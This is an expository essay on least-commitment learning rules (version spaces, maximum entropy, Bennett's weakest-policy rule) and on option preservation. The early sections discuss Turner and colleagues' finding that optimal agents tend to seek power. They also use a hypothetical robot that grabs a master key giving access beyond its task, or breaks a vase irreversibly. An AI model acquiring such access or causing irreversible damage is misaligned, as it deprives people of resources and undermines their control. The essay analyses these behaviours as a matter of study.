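# Least-commitment learning and the preservation of options

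## Two ways of keeping possibilities open

A learner follows a least-commitment rule when it adopts no claim or restriction beyond what the evidence requires. For example, a doctor whose test has ruled out two of five possible diseases keeps the other three on the list. Option preservation means acting so that more future states or outcomes stay reachable, as a traveller does by paying extra for a refundable ticket.

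In artificial intelligence, least-commitment rules are mostly a topic in the theory of learning and reasoning, while option preservation is a topic in AI safety. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, for most goals, an agent's optimal strategy is to keep a range of options available. They treat this as a form of seeking power, where power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

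The doctor and the traveller each keep something open that they could have closed. The doctor has not settled a question in her own mind, whereas the traveller has kept a possibility open in the world.

### The robot, the vase and the locked door

An example shows how the two differ. A cleaning robot has to cross a room and can do so in three ways. The direct path takes one minute but would knock over and break a vase, which can't be undone. Unlocking a door and going through takes two minutes, and the robot can lock the door again afterwards. Going round takes five minutes and disturbs neither the vase nor the door. Nobody has told the robot whether either is protected, meaning that the owner forbids breaking the vase or unlocking the door. The robot could also pick up a master key that opens every room, though none of the three routes requires it.

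The robot does not know which of four possibilities is true: the owner protects neither object, only the vase, only the door, or both. A second list contains the outcomes the robot can still bring about, such as being across the room with the vase whole. The two lists can change independently.

Suppose the robot knocks over the vase. All four possibilities about the owner's wishes remain, since breaking a vase is no evidence that its owner did not mind, but the robot can now reach fewer outcomes, and this loss is permanent. Now suppose instead that the owner explains that the vase is protected and the door is not. This rules out three of the four possibilities, but the robot can still physically do everything it could do before, including breaking the vase. If it picks up the master key, it can reach more outcomes without learning anything about the owner's wishes. And a robot that is certain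 nobody cares about the vase may still go round it. So neither kind of openness entails the other by definition, though one may still tend to bring about the other, which we cannot settle from the definitions alone.

Mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A learner that discards a possibility too early can usually restore it when contrary evidence arrives, provided it has kept some record of what it saw. A robot that breaks the vase cannot undo the damage. Keeping options open in the world can also deprive other people, unlike leaving a question open in memory. If the robot holds on to a master key, for example, the caretaker cannot use it.

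### Where "least commitment" comes from

The phrase "least commitment" comes from 1970s research on planners, programs that work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. This setting fits neither half of the distinction neatly. Researchers kept running into goals that interfere with one another. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, gives the example of someone who wants to paint a ladder and a ceiling. If a program arbitrarily puts the ladder first, the ladder will be wet when it is needed for painting the ceiling. The program must then backtrack, returning to the choice that failed and replanning from there. Trying every order is impractical because the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of actions, and ten actions already allow more than 3.6 million.

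HACKER, an early program by Gerald Sussman, assumed that subgoals were independent, committed to an arbitrary order, and fixed any problems that resulted. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed storing a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps have a fixed sequence and others do not, so that the program avoids "premature commitments" to an order. Cohen describes how Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, handles a trip to buy coffee. It begins with two goals, getting money and going to the coffee store, and leaves them unordered until it works out the details and finds that getting money requires being at the bank, which conflicts with being at the store. It then puts the bank first.

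Mark Stefik's program MOLGEN, which planned gene-cloning experiments, took the idea further by postponing the choice of materials as well as the order of steps. Stefik (1980), in *Planning with Constraints*, calls this method constraint posting. The program records the conditions an object must satisfy before choosing the object. In one plan, it recorded that a certain enzyme must not cut the rat-insulin gene that the experiment was meant to carry. The plan did not yet contain a cutting step to which the constraint could apply, so the program suspended that piece of work until another part of the plan supplied the step.

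Stefik (1981) argues in *Planning and Meta-Planning* that a planner needs to keep its options open because a decision about one part of a plan is likely to affect other parts. MOLGEN therefore made a decision only when the constraints it had gathered were enough to determine it. If the plan was still incomplete and no such decision remained, the program guessed by rating the choices available at each suspended step and taking the one with the highest rating. If the guess led to a contradiction, MOLGEN tried to undo the guess, but its method for doing so was primitive. When it could find no guess to retract, it printed an apology and quit.

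In Stefik's account, MOLGEN was guaranteed to make no wrong moves so long as it never had to guess. This guarantee holds only if the program's knowledge of genetics is right, and it does not ensure that the program will finish a plan. Some evidence that the method was robust came from an accident. A bug once made MOLGEN take up its tasks in exactly the reverse of the intended priority. The buggy version never completed a plan, but it still seemed to make the correct decisions after repeatedly starting and suspending tasks.

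Researchers disagreed about whether planners should delay decisions. Sacerdoti complained that HACKER wasted work by building wrong plans and then fixing them. Sussman and Ira Goldstein thought bugs were a normal part of solving hard problems, and Stefik quotes Goldstein's remark that many of them are "just manifestations of creative thinking". Stefik thought that guessing makes up for missing knowledge, so a program should guess, but only when it has to. People do not always delay decisions either. Cohen gives the example of someone who plans to buy groceries on the way to a football game because it is convenient, and later realises that the groceries will wilt during the game.

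David Marr, who studied human vision as a problem in computation, had already adopted a "principle of least commitment" in 1976, which meant avoiding any step that might later have to be undone. The principle was a reason to avoid methods that guess at an interpretation of an image and then test the guess. One problem Marr worked on was how the visual system judges depth by matching what the left eye sees with what the right eye sees. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are sixteen possible pairings, and only four are correct. A method that settles on a pairing early may later have to undo it, along with everything built on it. Marr allowed for exceptions, but he believed that anyone forced to break the principle was either making a mistake or attempting something very difficult.

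All of this work postponed choices inside a computation. MOLGEN only simulated its laboratory steps, so a bad guess wasted only computer time. The "options" that Stefik wanted a planner to keep open were blanks in an unfinished plan. Whoever carries out the plan has to fill them in. If the plan doesn't specify whether to paint the ladder or the ceiling first, the painter still has to start with one of them. Keeping options open then depends on what happens to the world, and describing that takes a different vocabulary.

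### Beliefs and actions in exact terms

A hypothesis is a candidate answer to a question a learner has not settled. The robot has four, one for each possible combination of rules about the vase and the door. A prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives its hypotheses before seeing the evidence. If the robot starts with a quarter on each and then learns that the vase is protected, it rules out two hypotheses and raises the other two to a half each. One least-commitment rule keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, and another spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, applies a similar idea to behaviour: once a learner has matched the cases it has seen, it should restrict itself as little as possible in unseen cases.

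For action, the usual model is the Markov decision process, which Turner and colleagues also use. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. Here it would include where the robot is, whether the vase is whole, whether the door is locked, and who has the key. An action takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. (Bennett uses the word differently, for a set of commitments that may permit several behaviours in the same situation.)

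How much detail a state needs can depend on the rules in force. Unlocking the door is reversible in the sense that it can be locked again. But if the owner forbids anyone ever to unlock it, relocking it does not undo the breach. To represent that rule, the state has to record whether anyone has ever unlocked the door, as well as whether it is locked now.

A reward function assigns each state a number that the agent tries to accumulate. The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much delay matters: each further step multiplies a reward by γ. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore collects

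R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward from following it from there. The optimal value is the highest value any policy achieves from that state.

For example, suppose each step lasts a minute and the reward function gives the robot 1 for each minute it spends on the far side of the room and 0 for each minute it spends elsewhere.

| Route | Arrival | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.99 |
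|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over the vase | 1 minute | 9.0 | 99.0 |
| Unlock the door | 2 minutes | 8.1 | 98.0 |
| Go round | 5 minutes | 5.9 | 95.1 |

The optimal policy breaks the vase in both columns. A more patient robot loses less by taking the long way round, about 4% of the optimal value instead of 34%, but it always loses something. The robot's beliefs about the owner don't affect this result, because the reward function gives the vase no weight. If a minute on the far side counted only while the vase was whole, the robot would earn no reward after breaking it, and at γ = 0.9 the best policy would be to unlock the door, for a value of 8.1. Breaking the vase loses everything the robot could have achieved under this reward function and nothing under the original one, so how much a lost option matters depends on the reward function used to measure the loss.

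Turner and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many reward functions, using a probability distribution on them. This distribution can represent an outside observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal. The robot's prior over what its owner wants looks similar, but it represents the robot's own uncertainty about what its owner forbids. Each optimal policy that Turner and colleagues study is optimal for a particular reward function, so an agent can be entirely sure of its goal and still be one of the many for which keeping options open is optimal.

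### Two questions about the robot

Suppose the robot learns by a least-commitment rule and keeps all four hypotheses because nothing has ruled any of them out. Does that make it any more likely to spare the vase, or to take the master key? The learning bias and the drive to preserve options might be alike only in form. Or one might be a cause of the other, in which case a designer who chose a cautious learner would also be influencing how it acts.

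The other question is what the robot should do, given that it has to cross before it knows the rules. Its uncertainty about the vase and the door concerns prohibitions, which are unknown requirements that some behaviour not occur. It may also face a demand, which is an unknown requirement that some behaviour be available, as when someone later wants a mop from a locked room. The natural response is to hedge, which means choosing an action that does acceptably under several hypotheses about what people want or forbid. Going round hedges against both prohibitions but takes four extra minutes. Taking the master key hedges against the demand for a mop, but the robot also gives itself access to every room. Under what conditions can an agent hedge safely against constraints it hasn't been told about?

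## Version spaces and maximum-entropy induction

The robot's four possibilities, which it crosses off as the owner explains the rules, form a small version space. A version space is the set of all hypotheses in a given language that fit the data seen so far. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, set out the general theory in 1982. A trainer labels a series of examples as belonging to a concept or not, and the learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels.

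### Learning by elimination

Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, illustrates the method with a learner that has to work out on which days a certain person enjoys a water sport. It sees four days, each described by six features:

| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
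| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No |
| 4 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes |

A hypothesis requires particular values for some features and leaves the others open, as in "sunny with a strong wind". If the sky has three possible values and each of five other features has two, there are 96 kinds of day and 973 different hypotheses, including one that no day satisfies.

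A computer could easily list 973 hypotheses, but larger problems have far too many to list, so the learner stores only the boundaries of the version space. One hypothesis is more general than another if it covers every day the other covers. Mitchell defines the general boundary as the set of the most general members of the version space, and the specific boundary as the set of the most specific ones. Every other member lies between the two.

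The candidate-elimination algorithm moves these boundaries towards each other. After a day the person enjoyed, the learner drops any hypothesis in the general boundary that excludes the day, and loosens the specific boundary just enough to include it. After a day the person did not enjoy, it drops any hypothesis in the specific boundary that includes the day, and tightens the general boundary just enough to exclude it.

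| After day | Specific boundary | General boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly the conditions of day 1 | Any day |
| 2 | The same, with humidity left open | Any day |
| 3 | Unchanged | Sunny; or warm air; or forecast "same" |
| 4 | Sunny, warm air, strong wind | Sunny; or warm air |

The hypothesis "any day" wrongly covers day 3, which the person disliked. There are three minimal ways to exclude day 3 while still covering days 1 and 2. Requiring normal humidity would also exclude day 3, but the person enjoyed day 2, which was humid. Day 4 rules out the forecast hypothesis, because the person enjoyed it although the forecast was for change. Three more hypotheses lie between the final boundaries (sunny with warm air, sunny with strong wind, and warm air with strong wind), so six of the original 973 survive.

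Suppose the learner answers questions about new days only when all six hypotheses agree. A sunny, warm day with a strong wind gets a unanimous yes, whatever the humidity, water and forecast. A rainy, cold day gets a unanimous no. On a sunny, warm day with a light wind, the hypotheses split three against three, so the learner gives no answer. It could ask the trainer about such a day, and either reply would halve the version space.

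If the true concept is in the language and the labels are correct, this learner never makes an error. A correct label cannot eliminate the true hypothesis, so it always remains, and any unanimous answer must match it.

The guarantee fails when the language cannot express the true concept. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learner with an unsuitable fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. Suppose the person likes sunny days and cloudy days but not rainy ones. The learner sees two enjoyable days, one sunny and one cloudy but otherwise identical. It cannot write "sunny or cloudy", so the most specific hypothesis that covers both accepts any sky, including a rainy one. The surviving hypotheses then unanimously and wrongly predict that the person would enjoy the same day in the rain. If the trainer then labels the rainy day "no", nothing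 in the language fits the data and the version space is empty. Such collapses happen easily, according to artint.info's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. An empty version space shows that something is wrong, but here only after the learner has made its mistake.

### Why elimination needs a bias

Giving the learner a language that can express every possible concept does not fix this, as Mitchell had already shown in 1980. With 96 kinds of day, there are 2⁹⁶ possible sets of enjoyable days. If the language has a hypothesis for each set, 2⁹² remain after four labelled days. For each remaining hypothesis that includes a given unseen day, another differs only in leaving that day out. Both fit the data, so the hypotheses split exactly in half on every unseen day, no matter how many examples the learner has studied. The learner can therefore classify only the days whose labels it already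 knows.

Mitchell used "bias" to mean any basis for preferring one hypothesis over another apart from fit with the data, and he concluded that a learner without a bias cannot generalise. A learner can get its bias from a restricted language, as candidate elimination does, or it can use a language that expresses everything and rank the hypotheses. Programs that learn decision trees, which are branching series of questions, can represent any true-or-false rule but favour small trees over large ones. Bennett's weakness, a count of the further commitments a hypothesis leaves open, is another way to rank hypotheses.

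The robot is like Mitchell's unbiased learner. Its four hypotheses cover every possible combination of protected objects, so it can't infer anything about the door from what it learns about the vase. After the owner explains that the vase is off limits, two hypotheses remain, one in which the door is also protected and one in which it isn't. If the robot instead assumed that owners protect either everything or nothing, learning about the vase would settle both questions. But this assumption could be false, and it would have come from the robot's designer rather than from any evidence.

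Going round is allowed under all four hypotheses. This agreement has the same weakness as the one about the rainy day, because the language contains no hypothesis in which the owner objects to the long route. If the route crosses a freshly varnished floor, the robot cannot represent the problem.

Refusing to go beyond the evidence can also keep a learner from reaching the right answer when the language is adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* compares two ornithologists who examine ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. The bold one conjectures that all ravens are black as soon as she sees a black one, and drops the conjecture if she sees one of another colour. The sceptical one asserts only what the evidence entails. If they find a raven that is not black, both reach the right answer. If all ravens are black, the bold ornithologist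 is right from her first conjecture, but the sceptic never answers the question.

In particle physics, a rule that commits to as much as possible has worked well. Oliver Schulte, a philosopher and computer scientist, studied a method that adopts conservation laws that permit every reaction physicists have observed and rule out as many unobserved ones as they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on current data, the method yields laws that make exactly the same predictions as the Standard Model's conservation laws, which include the conservation of electric charge. A least-commitment rule would have left open whether the unobserved reactions are possible. The case for least commitment therefore depends on the kind of problem and the consequences of errors, though Schulte's example doesn't show that bold rules are better in general.

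### The maximum-entropy rule

When the surviving hypotheses disagree, a version space doesn't indicate which answer is more likely. To assign probabilities to the answers, the physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the known facts. He described this distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

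The entropy of a distribution that gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to n outcomes is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all n outcomes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits.

A known fact often takes the form of an average: some quantity f(x) has the expected value F. To maximise entropy under this constraint and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, one uses the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, which makes log pᵢ equal to a constant plus a multiple of f(xᵢ). The solution is therefore

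pᵢ = exp(λ f(xᵢ)) / Z, where Z = exp(λ f(x₁)) + … + exp(λ f(xₙ))

λ is the value that makes the average equal F. If several averages are known, the exponent has one such term for each, as Jaynes (1968) set out in *Prior Probabilities*.

Jaynes's best-known example is a die that somebody has thrown many times. We know that the average roll was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5, but nobody kept a record of how often each face came up. Lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, give the maximum-entropy probabilities:

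| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05435 | 0.07877 | 0.11416 | 0.16545 | 0.23977 | 0.34749 |

Each probability is about 1.45 times the one before it. The entropy is 2.328 bits, somewhat less than for a fair die. Many other distributions also average 4.5. For example, a die that landed on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half would have an entropy of only 1 bit. But adopting that distribution would mean claiming that the die never lands on 6, which the average gives no reason to believe.

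Jaynes also connected the rule to counting. Of all the sequences of M throws that average 4.5, far more have frequencies close to those in the table than have any clearly different set of frequencies. The number of sequences with a given set of frequencies grows roughly as 2 to the power MH, so the ratio of sequences with the maximum-entropy frequencies to sequences of half 4s and half 5s grows by a factor of about 2.5 with each extra throw.

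A real die may not behave as the table predicts. According to Jaynes, the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to turn up if the calculation includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If the die has a hidden magnet that makes 2 and 5 unusually common, the prediction will fail, and persistent failure is a sign that a constraint is missing. Jaynes thought the rule was most useful when it failed in this way, and gave an example from the physics of about 1900. Josiah Willard Gibbs's theory of heat, which Jaynes read as an application of maximum entropy, gave the wrong heat capacities for real substances. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the founding ideas of quantum theory.

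Using the same rule, the robot gives each of the four hypotheses a probability of one quarter when it has no facts about its owner. Suppose it knows that 80% of owners protect their vases and 30% protect their doors, but not how often the same owner protects both. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives 24% to both, 56% to the vase alone, 6% to the door alone and 14% to neither, which is the same as treating the two rules as independent. Jaynes regarded this as a virtue, since a learner with no information about a correlation shouldn't assume there is one. But it brings back the difficulty Mitchell found, because learning that this owner protects the vase leaves the probability for the door at 30%. If careful owners tend to protect both, the robot will underestimate the risk until it gets data on how often owners protect both.

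### A hedge against the worst distribution

One argument for maximising entropy treats the choice of distribution as a game. A forecaster assigns a probability to each outcome and then incurs a penalty of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. This penalty, called logarithmic loss, is small when q is close to 1 and infinite when q is 0. She knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set, such as the distributions with a mean of 4.5, and she wants to keep her expected loss low even under the distribution in that set that is worst for her.

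Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, analysed this game in terms of codes. An observer chooses a code that assigns a string of digits to each outcome, and the observer's loss is the average length of the strings. An opponent called nature chooses a distribution consistent with what the observer knows. Topsøe proved that if the set of allowed distributions is convex (any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed) and their entropies have a finite upper limit, then the observer has exactly one optimal strategy, and the average length it guarantees is that limit. When some allowed distribution reaches the maximum entropy, the optimal code is the one suited to that distribution.

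Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for facts about averages, and the die illustrates it. A forecaster who uses the maximum-entropy probabilities loses 4.20 bits if a 1 comes up, and the loss falls by equal steps to 1.52 bits for a 6. Because the steps are equal, her expected loss depends only on the average roll, so it is 2.328 bits under every distribution that averages 4.5, including the half-4, half-5 one. If the true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, any other forecast has a higher expected loss than this, because only the true probabilities minimise expected logarithmic loss. Every other forecast therefore has a worse worst case. A forecaster who ignores the average and treats the die as fair also has the same expected loss under every distribution, but it is 2.585 bits a throw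 rather than 2.328.

The maximum-entropy rule is therefore a hedge in an exact sense, but only for this kind of loss. Grünwald and Dawid extend the result by defining the entropy for each loss function as the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve if she knows the distribution. Under suitable conditions, maximising this generalised entropy leads to the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

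The choice of loss function can change what the robot does. Leaving the door aside, suppose that breaking a protected vase is as bad as a six-minute delay, while going round adds four minutes. With no facts about the owner, ordinary maximum entropy gives a probability of one half that the vase is protected. Breaking it then has an expected loss of three minutes, so a robot that minimises expected loss will break it. Going round has the better worst case, a loss of four minutes rather than six. If p is the probability of protection, Grünwald and Dawid's entropy for this problem is the smaller of 6p and 4, which reaches its maximum when p is at least two thirds. A robot that chooses the action with the best worst case therefore acts as if the probability of protection were at least two thirds, rather than the one half given by ordinary maximum entropy.

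Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They warn that worst-case methods have their own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities given new evidence. Their theorem is a reason to use maximum entropy for someone who already wants protection against the worst case, but it cannot show that a learner should want that protection.

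### Dividing up the possibilities

The oldest objection to spreading probability evenly is that the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, gives a simple case. A person who is "fair" between blue and not blue gives blue a probability of one half, but if she is fair between blue, red and yellow, she gives it one third. Kelly concludes that there is no neutral starting point and that the choice is always which bias to adopt.

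The designer can also divide the robot's list of hypotheses in several ways. The designer might think the number of objects the owner protects is what matters, and spread probability evenly over none, one and two. Or the designer might begin by asking whether the owner protects anything at all. For each starting division, the table below gives every group equal probability, then splits that probability equally among the hypotheses in the group.

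| Even spread over | Neither | Vase only | Door only | Both | Chance the vase is protected | Chance the door is, given that the vase is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four combinations | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The number of protected objects | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Nothing or something | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The middle row is surprising because a robot that starts with an even spread over the number of protected objects can generalise, even though it gives the vase a probability of one half. When it learns that the vase is protected, it raises the probability for the door from one half to two thirds. It has no evidence that the two rules go together, but its designer introduced that assumption by treating each number of protected objects as equally likely. Kelly similarly remarks that it is unsurprising that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap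 could derive the uniformity of nature, because his starting probabilities favoured uniform possibilities.

Unanimous voting partly avoids this problem. Splitting one of the six hypotheses about the water sport into two that make the same predictions may change the result of a majority vote, but not of a unanimous one. Unanimous voting does require the truth to be on the list, however finely the list is divided.

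Jaynes acknowledged a version of the objection. For continuous quantities, he wrote, maximum entropy gives different results depending on which parameter describes the problem. His remedy started from the consistency principle that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same information. If changing the units or moving the origin produces an equivalent problem, the change must not affect the probabilities, and sometimes only one distribution meets this condition.

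The test case is Joseph Bertrand's 1889 puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints uniformly around the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint uniformly over the disc. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the question has a unique answer. Since Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, the answer must not depend on them, and this leaves only 1/2. Jaynes added that someone throwing straws at a circle would be by far the most likely to observe the distribution that gives 1/2, because it takes the least skill to produce.

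Philosophers still dispute this reply. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, distinguishes two strategies for resolving the paradox. Jaynes tries to show that the question is well posed. The other strategy treats it as several different questions, and Shackel argues that this fails in the form Louis Marinoff gave it. Jaynes's strategy faces a difficulty because the same symmetries can take more than one mathematical form, depending on the procedure that selects the chord, and a suitable choice can recover each of Bertrand's answers.

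Jaynes was more confident about discrete cases, where he thought maximum entropy might be the final solution. The robot's hypotheses are discrete, but for them the reply from invariance is only a partial answer. If the robot knows nothing that distinguishes the vase from the door, swapping them should not change its probabilities, so "vase only" and "door only" must be equally likely. All three rows of the table satisfy this condition. To single out the top row, the robot would also have to treat "protected" and "unprotected" as interchangeable for each object separately. That is a substantive claim about vase owners, who rarely see the two as interchangeable.

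A more modest reply is to assign equal probabilities only where one knows of a symmetry in the world. An ordinary die is a cube of roughly uniform material, so there is a physical reason to treat its faces alike and no comparable reason to give "six" and "not six" equal chances. This supports the usual practice with dice and cards, but it doesn't help a robot that knows of no such symmetry among its owner's wishes. Facts about how owners behave would help that robot more than a better way of counting the possibilities.

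Another approach avoids spreading the probability at all. A belief function assigns weight to sets of possibilities without having to divide it among their members, and the degree of belief in a claim is the total weight on the sets that entail it. In the early 1990s Yen-Teh Hsia and Philippe Smets developed a least-commitment principle for such functions. Among the belief functions that satisfy the known facts, it selects the one that supports every claim as little as possible. A robot with no information puts all its weight on the full set of four hypotheses. It then has zero belief both that the owner protects the vase and that the owner does not, and redrawing the list changes neither figure. But zero belief on both sides gives the robot no odds to act on. When a decision is due, Smets's method turns the weights into probabilities by sharing each set's weight equally among its members,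 so the robot again has to choose which list to use.

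## Choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, also starts from a fixed list of possibilities. From the hypotheses that fit, his learner picks the one that leaves the most further commitments open, rather than keeping them all or spreading probability over them. Bennett called the number of further commitments a hypothesis leaves open its weakness until 2026, when he renamed it freedom because people hated the old name.

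### Counting further commitments

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) builds its definitions from states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A program is any set of states. For example, "the box is red" is the set of states in which the box is red. A vocabulary is the set of programs available to the learner. A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together, like several claims joined by "and". A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its programs and possibly more. The extension of a statement is the set of all its completions, including the statement itself, and its weakness is the size of that set.

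Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to “Is Complexity An Illusion?”*, gives a vocabulary of four programs, which we can read as "the box is red", "the box is blue", "the label is red" and "the label is blue". Simmons chose the states so that any combination of the four can hold, which gives 16 statements.

| Statement | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 16 |
| The box is red | 8 |
| The box is red and the label is red | 4 |
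| All four programs | 1 |

A task consists of inputs, which are partial descriptions, and correct outputs, which are some of the completions of those inputs. A policy is also a statement, and it permits any output that contains everything in the policy. A policy is correct when, among the completions of the inputs, it permits all the correct outputs and no others. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest correct policy, which he sums up as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

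Weakness is a property of a single hypothesis, whereas the size of a version space is the number of hypotheses in it. Mitchell's water-sport example ended with six hypotheses. The broadest, "warm air", covers 48 of the 96 kinds of day, and the narrowest covers 8. If we count the days a hypothesis covers as the possibilities it leaves open, "warm air" is the weakest. The weakest hypothesis restricts as little as possible, but it can still make a bold prediction. "Warm air" predicts that the person will enjoy a warm day in the rain, while Mitchell's learner would give no answer about that day.

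Simmons aimed to show that a very simple task can have no correct policy. The inputs are a red box and a blue box, and the correct outputs are a red box labelled red and a blue box labelled blue. A policy that permits both outputs can contain only what they have in common. They have nothing in common, so only the empty policy is left, and it permits every label, so it doesn't work. Simmons also ran a program that tried each of the other 15 policies and found none that worked. An ordinary classifier would use a conditional rule (if the box is red, label it red; if it is blue, label it blue), but a policy in Bennett's sense can only join claims with "and".

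In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) answers that one can add to the vocabulary a program that tells the classes apart. A program for "the label matches the colour", for instance, could serve as the policy. But then whoever chooses the vocabulary has to supply the right concept before learning starts, which is the difficulty with fixed languages that Utgoff and Mitchell described.

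### The case for the weakest policy

Suppose a learner has seen some cases and will face others later. Bennett calls the cases it has seen a child task. A parent task includes all the child's inputs and correct outputs, plus further inputs. The learner knows only the child, and generalises if it picks a policy that is also correct for the parent.

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argued that the weakest policy is the likeliest to generalise. All policies that are correct for the child permit the same completions of its inputs, so if one policy is weaker than another, its extra completions must lie outside the child task. Let n be the number of statements outside the child, and m the number of those that a given policy permits. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of outside statements, and 2ᵐ of them contain only statements the policy permits.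 Assuming that all tasks are equally likely, Bennett concluded that the policy generalises with probability

2ᵐ / 2ⁿ

Each additional outside statement that a policy permits doubles this probability, so the weakest policy has the best chance.

However, this count doesn't match the definition of a correct policy. A policy whose extension contains a set of outside statements excludes none of them, but it may still permit wrong answers. For any given inputs, a policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs, the completions it permits. So if each pairing of inputs and outputs counts as one task and all tasks are equally likely, every policy that fits the child is correct for the same number of parents, regardless of its weakness.

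In his thesis, Bennett credits Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks, an error he calls significant. The repaired proof treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if their inputs differ, and it counts only parents that are not equivalent to one another. He also explains that he had been counting "policy tasks", where a policy's task is the largest one in which everything the policy permits is correct. The formula and the conclusion stay the same.

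This repair changes the assumption as well as the proof. The even spread now covers groups of tasks rather than individual tasks, and grouping them by their outputs is a choice, like the choice of colour categories in Kelly's example. The new count still includes every possible set of permitted outside statements, but many of these sets do not belong to any task for which the policy is correct, because such a task's outputs must include every completion of its inputs that the policy permits. The formula does correctly give a different probability, the chance that the policy permits every statement on a random list of statements that must remain possible.

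Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely by saying that any other assumption would be unnecessary. He accepts that another rule can beat weakness on a hand-picked pair of child and parent tasks. But if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the learner can predict them no better than Mitchell's unbiased learner could, and a policy can at most avoid ruling them out. Bennett also shows that the best hypothesis for a learner with no data is the empty one, which assumes nothing.

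### A test on binary arithmetic

The 2023 paper also reports experiments on binary addition and multiplication. Each string had four bits of input, enough for two numbers from 0 to 3, followed by four bits of output, so there were 16 strings for each operation. In each trial, the program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from every string, and the learner had to restore it. The learner saw between 4 and 14 complete strings and found two policies that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest (the one with the minimum description length). A policy counted as generalising only if it recovered all 16 strings and no wrong ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials at each setting, with fewer when there were more examples because those trials took longer.

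| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest policy | Shortest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 | .10 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 | .13 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 | .24 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 | .01 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 | .08 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 | .21 |

With 14 examples of addition, the 95% margins of error are about .11 and .10, so the gap is probably not due to chance. With 6 examples, the two rules did about equally well. Bennett reported that the weakest policy generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The upper figure comes from multiplication, where both rules nearly always failed and the rates were .05 and .01. His later papers mistakenly describe the same range as an improvement of 110–500%, when it is an improvement of 10–400%.

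A policy that allowed both values of a missing bit would fail these trials, so they were harder on permissive policies than the theorem is. They give some evidence that weak policies can do well even when permitting too much counts as an error. But the evidence is narrow, because it covers two very regular operations in one logical language, and a learner with 14 examples had only two strings left to get right. Bennett also measured the share of the 16 correct strings that each policy permitted. With 14 examples of addition, this was .98 for the weakest policy and .91 for the shortest, but the measure favours permissive policies because it ignores wrong strings.

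Earlier studies by others gave similar results. According to *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb reported in 1994 that a classifier's generality predicted its performance better than the complexity of its written form did, on a wide range of standard learning tasks. In the same year, Murphy and Pazzani found that the simplest decision trees that fitted the data were less accurate than slightly more complex ones on several artificial tasks. Murphy later showed that this depended on the target, and that preferring simplicity worked well when the target was simple.

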